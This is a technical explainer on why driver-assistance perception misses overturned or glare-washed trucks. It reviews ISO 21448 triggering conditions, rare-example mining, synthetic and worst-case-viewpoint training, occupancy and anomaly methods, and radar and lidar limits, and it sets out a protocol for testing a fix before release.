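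Its central term is *triggering condition*, a specific condition in a driving scenario that causes or contributes to a dangerous reaction from the system. A truck on its side or a saturated white trailer could be such a condition. The underlying weakness in the system is called a *functional insufficiency*, and it may lie in performance or in specification. A detector with low recall for overturned trucks has a performance insufficiency. Emergency braking that engineers never designed to respond to crossing traffic, as in the Florida crashes, looks more like a specification insufficiency, which better training data coverage alone would not fix.

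The standard requires developers to identify possible triggering conditions and judge whether the system's response to each is acceptable. They must then evaluate known dangerous scenarios, estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones, and continue monitoring after the car goes on sale. The standard suggests tests with "a high coverage of relevant scenarios" and its bibliography cites NIST's work on combinatorial testing, so a table of cells and slices is consistent with it.

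The standard largely leaves developers to decide how much coverage is enough. Its examples of acceptance criteria and test targets use letters instead of numbers, such as one accident per "X km" or a test run of "Y" hours. There is also little agreement on how to list the conditions. In the master's thesis *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) states that no mature method exists for identifying them systematically.

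Coverage of unknown scenarios is even harder to measure. ASAM's *EVOLVING LANDSCAPES OF COLLABORATIVE TESTING FOR ADAS & AD* summarises the standard as requiring evidence that the chance of encountering further unknown, unsafe scenarios is sufficiently low. A table of cells can't provide that evidence, because it lists only conditions that somebody thought of.

The Good–Turing estimate, a rule from statistics, roughly predicts the chance that the next rare event will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of rare events recorded. If a fleet has logged 2,000 rare events and 300 kinds have occurred only once, that chance is about 300 ÷ 2,000, or 15%. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it would be too low for a fleet about to expand into a new country. It is also too low if the logs leave out events that the cameras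 missed.

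## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

The right remedy depends on which step lost the object. If the sensor or the image processing lost it, developers can start with exposure control, a wider dynamic range or raw sensor input, because more training images cannot restore detail that is missing from the image. If the picture was clear but the detector mistook a truck's roof for a wall, a better sensor does little. Developers can instead add training examples or use software that detects obstacles without classifying them. Radar and lidar can back up the cameras in either case.

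### Searching a fleet for rare examples

A fleet records far more driving than people can label, so developers need software to pick out the scenes worth labelling. At Waymo, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, tested a search of this kind:

1. They trained a lidar-based detector on a tenth of the Waymo Open Dataset's training recordings and ran it on the rest, whose labels they withheld.
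2. For each detected object, a second network used the detector's features to estimate the probability density p of such an object. Its rareness score was −log p, so an object with a tenth of another's density scored 2.3 higher.
3. People labelled the highest-scoring objects, following each one through its whole recording. Software labelled everything else.
4. They retrained the detector on all these labels.

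People labelled only 1,268 objects this way, about 3% of those available. Average precision for vehicles more than 7 metres long rose from 43.6 to 57.1. A detector trained entirely on human labels scored 60.2 for these vehicles and 90.0 for ordinary ones, so large vehicles remained difficult to detect even with every label available.

The researchers also trained five detectors and looked for objects on which the detectors disagreed. Detectors can disagree because an object is rare, but also because it is far away or mostly hidden, and more examples help little in those cases. When the researchers discarded distant objects and those with few laser points, the share of large vehicles among the selected objects rose from 14% to 25%, compared with 2.6% under random selection.

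When developers already know what is missing, a simpler search may be enough. Choosing the objects with the largest predicted boxes scored 49.8 for large vehicles, compared with 48.3 for the rareness search under similar conditions. For overturned trucks, developers could look for unusually wide, low boxes or search text descriptions of the images. *VLMine* (2024) has a vision-language model describe camera images in keywords, then selects the images with uncommon keywords. This could find an overturned truck that the detector missed altogether, which Jiang and colleagues' method could not do because it scores only detected objects.

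### Adding rendered and generated vehicles

If the search finds only a few dozen overturned trucks, developers can create synthetic examples. *Augmented Reality based Simulated Data (ARSim) with multi-view consistency* (2024) inserts synthetic objects into recordings of real drives, which keeps the road and background realistic. *SynthDrive* (2025) reports that adding 20% more data, all of it synthetic, raised average precision on nuScenes by 2.1% overall and by 4.0% for motorcycles. In a separate test with warning signs and tripods, the gain was 3.5%.

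Some reported gains may come from longer training instead of the new images. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, note that earlier studies often trained on synthetic data first and real data afterwards, which doubled the training time. When they trained a detector on real data alone for twice as long, its average precision rose from 34.5 to 38.4. The best earlier method with generated data reached 38.1 after the same amount of training. Their own method, which inserts 3D models into real videos, reached 38.7 with 420 added samples, but its gain of 0.3 over real data alone could easily be due to chance.

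The same doubling raised the combined detection score on nuScenes by 3.5 points. *InstaDrive* (2026) reports a gain of 3.6 points from generated data, but if its detector had also trained for longer, the extra training could account for much of that gain.

Longer training is much less likely to explain an improvement when the added images target a specific gap. *M4World* (2026) describes a *world model*, a network that generates video of a scene, and applies it to trucks carrying large trees. Branches hide most of the truck from behind, and hundreds of thousands of hours of driving contained fewer than five clips of these trucks. The researchers adapted the model to a few rare clips, generated 500 new ones, and added them to 50,000 real clips. Recall for tree-carrying trucks rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, while average precision on ordinary traffic stayed almost the same (66.7 and 66.8).

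This is the most encouraging result for overturned trucks, but the test set had only 99 boxes. If the boxes were independent, the 95% interval for the new recall would be about 60% to 78%, but they probably show only a handful of trucks, so the real uncertainty is larger. If any of those trucks also appeared in the clips used to adapt the generator, the result overstates the gain.

Newer systems automate the choice of what to generate. In *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026), an agent based on GPT-6 receives hints about the detector's weak categories and adds objects from those categories to the first frame of a real scene. A video generator then produces the remaining frames. But if the categories are as broad as "truck", good recall for upright trucks will hide poor recall for overturned ones. The generated data also needs variety. *Cosmos 3* (2026), from NVIDIA, includes a synthetic driving dataset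 built around rare scenarios such as emergency vehicles and poor visibility, but it draws on only 10 categories of vehicle models and nine maps.

Waymo (2026) introduced a world model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera images and matching lidar data from a written description of a scene. Waymo's examples include a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage, so a video of a real rollover could become a test for both sensors.

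Waymo presents the model mainly as a way to test its driving software and gives no figure for any improvement in detection. The model's lidar data are also predictions, so they can't prove that a real lidar would receive enough reflections from an overturned truck. Generated pictures are as poor a test of overexposure as digitally brightened ones.

### Training on worst-case viewpoints

Rendering random views wastes effort on those that the network already classifies correctly. ViewFool, a 2022 method by Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, instead searches for the views that cause the most errors. It builds a 3D representation of an object from photographs, renders it from many angles, and moves the camera towards views that a classifier gets wrong.

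Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, turned this search into a training method that solves

minimise over W: the sum over all objects of max over p [average loss on views drawn from p + λ × H(p)]

W stands for the network's weights and p for a distribution of camera positions around one object. The loss is high when the network gives the right class a low probability. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 3.0 when it is 0.05. H(p) measures how spread out the views are, and λ sets how much that spread counts. The inner step searches for a varied set of views with high loss, and the outer step adjusts the network to classify them correctly.

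The researchers used 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 classes, training on nine objects from each class and testing on the tenth. The table shows accuracy on the worst-case views of the test objects.

| Training images | ResNet-50, % correct | ViT-B/16, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 9.0 | 29.1 |
| Plus renders from common viewpoints | 19.3 | 46.5 |
| Plus renders from random viewpoints | 33.5 | 67.3 |
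| Plus renders from worst-case viewpoints | 59.6 | 83.1 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs changed by less than half a percentage point. Accuracy on real photographs of unusual views improved only slightly. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in odd positions, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%.

The training images showed objects from the upper hemisphere. A truck on its side with its roof towards the camera looks roughly like an upright truck seen from above, so these images could help in a case like the crash in Taiwan. If the truck tips the other way, its underside faces the camera, and the training images don't show that view. The method also trains classifiers, so it hasn't yet been shown to help a detector find objects it had missed.

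A follow-up, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), adds a mathematical guarantee for viewpoint changes up to a certain size. This guarantee could support a safety argument if it covers a roll of 90 degrees.

#### Whether the gains reach other vehicles

A developer needs to know whether training on 20 models of overturned truck will help a classifier recognize a twenty-first, or an overturned bus. The evidence is mixed for new models of a familiar type. AlexNet barely improved on new objects in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, whereas Ruan and colleagues' networks improved greatly, perhaps because Ruan and colleagues used far more objects.

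There is less reason to expect gains for vehicle types missing from the added data. Neither experiment left out a whole class, and M4World tested the same unusual truck that it had added. When Jiang and colleagues selected only large vehicles for labelling, the detector improved on large vehicles but not on ordinary ones. Until somebody tests this directly, developers should include every common vehicle type in the poses that matter.

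### Estimating occupied space

*Occupancy prediction* estimates which parts of the space ahead are filled, so the car can avoid an obstacle that it has not identified. A typical camera-based system works in four steps:

1. It divides the space around the car into small cells, for example cubes with sides of 0.4 metres.
2. A network combines features from all the cameras and assigns them to these cells.
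3. For each cell, the network estimates the probability that something fills it, and often a class as well.
4. The planning software treats cells above a threshold as obstacles, whatever their class.

If a truck 12 metres long and 2.5 metres high lies on its side across the road, the face towards the car covers about 190 such cells. Detecting only half of them is still more than enough for the car to brake. If a detector instead gives the whole truck a single score just below the threshold, the car has no detection to brake for.

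But the network still has to learn what filled space looks like. *LOC* (2025) notes that such networks typically train on a fixed set of classes and cannot handle unknown ones. A catch-all class is one way to address this. *ODG* (2025) reports results on a version of Waymo's data that has a "General Object" class, and *O3N* (2026) merges the classes it treats as new into a single "unknown" class during training. The network can then learn that unnamed things take up space, but only from the examples in that class.

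Performance also falls in unfamiliar surroundings. *OccProphet* (2025) did worse on a dataset it had not trained on, and *FreeOcc* (2026) found that learned methods overfit to particular cameras and labels, though its tests were indoors. *OccAny* (2026), which is designed for unfamiliar cameras and cities, did better than general methods for estimating 3D shape and was competitive with some methods trained on the test domain.

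These benchmarks score the overlap between predicted and true cells, not recall for overturned trucks. In a grid that reaches 40 metres in each direction and 6.4 metres up, the face of the truck fills only 0.03% of the 640,000 cells. Such a grid would also be too short for motorway speeds, and extending it to 100 metres in each direction would take 4 million cells of the same size.

### Flagging what doesn't fit

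*Anomaly segmentation* marks the parts of a picture that do not look like any familiar class. In one of the simplest versions:

1. A network gives each pixel a probability for every class it knows, such as road, sky, wall and truck.
2. The software subtracts the highest probability from 1 to get an anomaly score.
3. It marks every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. It groups neighbouring marked pixels into a possible obstacle.

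If a pixel on the road gets a probability of 0.97 for "road", its score is 0.03. A pixel on a truck's roof might get 0.38 for "wall" and 0.33 for "truck", which gives a score of 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the software marks the roof pixel but not the road pixel. If the network instead gives the roof pixel 0.96 for "wall", its score is 0.04 and the software misses it.

Researchers usually report the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the unusual ones. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports that on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a benchmark of unexpected road obstacles, this share fell from 10.4% with the simple method from 2017 to 2.5% with one from 2023, while average precision rose from 40 to 71. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 2.9% on a different benchmark, which has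 larger and more varied anomalies.

In a 1,280 by 960 picture, 2.9% is still about 35,000 pixels, more than five times the area of a truck lying across the road 100 metres away. Many may be scattered or beside the road, and the software can ignore those, but a car can't brake for every marked region.

The tests also measure how well software detects unknown objects, rather than known objects in unusual poses. RoadObstacle21, for example, contains 31 types of obstacle in 12 road, lighting and weather conditions, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). Systems such as *SAFe* (2026) train on street scenes with 19 classes, including "truck". Because an overturned truck belongs to a known class, a good score on unknown objects doesn't show that the software would flag it. *DriveOSS* (2026), which applies unknown-object detection to lidar points, sets the threshold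 on separate data before the final test. Developers should do the same with overturned trucks.

#### When the picture has no contrast

Neither anomaly scoring nor occupancy prediction is a dependable backup when a white trailer and the sky behind it both have pixel values of 4,095. The network may give the trailer's pixels a probability of 0.98 for "sky", so their anomaly score is only 0.02. Occupancy prediction estimates distance partly from details that appear in several cameras or successive frames, and a uniform white patch has none. The network might infer the trailer from its wheels, its shadow or where the road disappears, but these cues may also be overexposed or missing.

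### What radar and lidar add

Radar and lidar send out their own signals, so a bright sky does not hide a trailer from them the way it can from a camera. Both can still miss it for other reasons.

#### Radar and stationary obstacles

Radar measures how fast an object is getting closer. If a car travels at speed v, a stationary object at an angle θ from straight ahead approaches at

closing speed = v × cos θ

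When a car travels at 110 km/h, an overturned truck straight ahead and a bridge over the road both approach it at 30.6 metres per second, and a sign 10 degrees to the side approaches at 30.1. The software can calculate which reflections come from stationary objects, but it can't tell from speed alone which of those objects are in the way.

A radar with poor vertical resolution cannot distinguish a truck from a bridge 100 metres ahead and 5 metres above the road, because the bridge is less than 3 degrees above the horizontal. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites road tests in which overhead structures triggered two of ten automatic braking events. Designers often respond by discarding stationary reflections. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022) describes a race car that does this because of frequent false detections. *RaMOD* (2026), which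 detects moving objects, also suppresses stationary reflections, but as a result it misses some road users moving in the same direction as the car at a much lower speed.

A crossing trailer can also look stationary to radar. If it crosses at 5 metres per second, a point on its side 2 metres off-centre and 60 metres away moves towards or away from the radar at only 0.17 metres per second (5 × 2 ÷ 60). *SAFERad* (2025) puts the speed resolution of most automotive radars at around 0.25 metres per second. A filter that removes stationary objects could therefore discard a moving trailer like those in the Florida crashes. A radar that measures height more finely would reduce the need for such a filter.

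#### Lidar and its detectors

Lidar detectors are usually trained on upright vehicles too. Jiang and colleagues reported low scores for large vehicles from a detector that used lidar, even though those vehicles were presumably upright. In an example from *FOMO-3D* (2026), a lidar-only detector labels a vehicle as a cyclist. Combining lidar with a general-purpose image model corrected most such errors.

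Merging all of a lidar detector's classes into one called "object" is not enough, according to *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025). A more promising backup is the method in *Perception Simplex* (2022), which uses no learning and looks for surfaces that rise steeply from the ground. The paper shows that the method must detect an obstacle at a given distance if enough laser beams hit it and its surface is steep enough. At 100 metres, beams separated vertically by 0.2 degrees are 35 centimetres apart, so about seven hit a truck 2.5 metres high. If the separation is 2 degrees, the gap is 3.5 metres and the beams may all miss the truck.

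Such a rule works regardless of the truck's pose, but it needs enough laser light to reflect back to the sensor. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows a black car that returned almost no laser points in the rain, next to a white one that looked normal. Fog and dust also scatter laser light. The white surfaces most likely to saturate a camera are among the easier ones for lidar to detect, so the two sensors work well together in sunlight.

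How the software combines the sensors matters as much as the sensors do. Suppose the camera misses 40% of overturned trucks, lidar misses 10%, and the misses are independent. If either sensor can trigger braking, the car misses 4% of the trucks. If both must agree, it misses 46%, more than with the camera alone. In practice, the two sensors will probably miss the same trucks more often than chance would predict, so a car that brakes when either sensor detects a truck will miss more than 4%. It will also brake for false detections from either sensor.

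### Comparing the options

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose missing from the training data | Search fleet recordings | Labelling, and a large fleet | Too few examples of rare combinations |
| Pose missing from the training data | Rendered or generated vehicles | 3D models, computing, checks against photographs | The network may learn only the added models |
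| Pose missing from the training data | Training on worst-case viewpoints | Repeated rendering and training | Small gains on real photographs; views from below |
| Object the detector cannot name | Occupancy prediction | 3D labels and computing power in the car | Unfamiliar surfaces, short range, no contrast |
| Object the detector cannot name | Anomaly segmentation | More false alarms | Confident wrong labels, no contrast |
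| Edge lost in the sensor or image processing | Better exposure, sensor or raw input | Retuning, new hardware or new training data | Fog, dust and strong stray light |
| Either pose or exposure | Radar | Extra hardware and false braking | Filters that discard stationary objects |
| Either pose or exposure | Lidar | More expensive hardware | Dark wet surfaces, fog, detectors trained on upright vehicles |
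| Object tracked, but the braking rule excludes it | New braking rule | False braking | Errors in judging the car's path |

No single remedy in the table is enough for a white truck lying on its side in bright sun. A developer would probably need better camera exposure, more overturned trucks in the training data, and a rule that brakes for stationary obstacles.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

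Tesla dropped radar in 2021, while Waymo uses lidar as well as cameras. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He added that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution. Tesla would also have a considerable cost advantage if Musk turned out to be right, according to trend.at's *US-Behörde vertieft Prüfung von Teslas Selbstfahr-Technik*.

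Waymo says that cameras excel at visual detail, while lidar provides "valuable complementary signals like precise depth". It also reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles.

Radar can cause false braking or block a correct camera detection, so the argument about noise is sound, but it applies only to a particular radar and a particular way of using it. 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek article, reports that Musk acknowledged in private messages that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, and that he objected only that no satisfactory radar was available. This account is secondhand, but it is consistent with his public argument. The internal document "Radar Saves Us" might show whether Tesla's engineers agreed, if NHTSA publishes it.

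The comparison with people shows that driving by sight is possible, but it doesn't show that today's cameras and networks are good enough. People recognise overturned objects far better than most vision networks do, and they also crash in glare and fog. Waymo's mileage is stronger evidence that its cars work, but it doesn't separate the effect of lidar from the other differences between the two companies.

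Overall crash rates won't soon show whether a remedy works. Tesla claims that FSD is 10 times safer than human drivers, and US senators have asked for proof, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). Even a well-supported figure would reflect the combined performance of FSD and the drivers who supervise it and intervene when it fails. It would also be of little use for measuring rare failures. If a system hit an overturned or washed-out vehicle once every 50 million miles, 200 million miles would contain about four such crashes, too few to distinguish it reliably from a system that had half as many.

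A direct comparison would be quicker. A car with cameras, radar and lidar could record the same glare, fog and overturned vehicles with all three, and developers could run the best camera-only software and the best combined software on those recordings. Each version would need to be trained for its own sensors, since switching lidar off in software designed around it would bias the test against the camera-only version. Developers would compare recall at the required stopping distance and false braking per mile. Extra sensors would be hard to justify if the camera-only version did as well on both. But if it missed many more obstacles in glare, better average performance elsewhere would not make up for that in a car without a driver.

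On current evidence, a second type of sensor has a clear advantage for dealing with overexposure because it does not depend on the same light. Its advantage for unusual poses is less certain unless the software can react to a solid shape without recognising it.

### Testing a fix before release

A developer who has chosen a remedy, such as adding rendered images of overturned trucks to the training data, should decide how to test it before seeing any results.

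1. *Fix the test slice.* The developer chooses the vehicles, poses, distances and light conditions in advance, along with the recall that counts as a pass. Real crash scenes are best. The dataset in *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025) contains labelled accidents on a German motorway, recorded by day and night, but by roadside cameras and lidar, so the viewpoint differs from a car's.

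2. *Keep some vehicle models out of training.* Of 20 truck models, the developer might train on 14 and test on the other 6. Leaving out a whole type, such as buses, would show whether the gain extends further.

3. *Train a control version.* It trains for just as long as the new version but without the added trucks. Otherwise the developer may credit the trucks with a gain that came from extra training.

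4. *Measure recall at the required stopping distance.* At 110 km/h, the software must confirm a truck about 93 metres away, so a detection that first appears at 30 metres counts as a miss.

5. *Count new false braking.* The developer replays ordinary drives through both versions and counts the times each would have braked for nothing.

The invented results below show why all five are necessary.

| Measure | Control version | With added trucks |
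|---|---|---|
| Recall for overturned trucks, models used in training | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Recall for overturned trucks, new models | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Recall for upright trucks | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| False braking events in 1 million km | 10 | 16 |

The added trucks raised recall by 0.48 for familiar models but by only 0.24 for new ones, so half of the apparent gain does not carry over to new models. The increase in false braking from 10 to 16 events could be chance, since the difference between two counts of this size typically varies by about 5 (the square root of 10 + 16). If the same rates held over 10 million kilometres, the counts would be 100 and 160, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the increase.

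The developer should also compare the new version with the control truck by truck. Suppose the new version finds 24 trucks that the control missed but misses 3 that the control found. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 1 in 20,000 tests. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the developer should still explain the 3 new misses before release.

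Finally, the developer reruns the data from the original crash, which must also stay out of training. The new version should keep the object at the step where the old one lost it, and trigger braking early enough. The recording is valid only until the moment the new software would have braked, because braking would have changed the car's position. From there, a simulation has to calculate whether the car would have stopped.

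A new exposure setting is harder to check because it cannot be applied to frames the camera has already recorded. The developer has to recreate the scene, for example by parking a white trailer against a bright sky, and film it with the old and new settings. Outsiders cannot properly do either check for the crash in Taiwan, because nobody has published the car's frames or its exposure settings.
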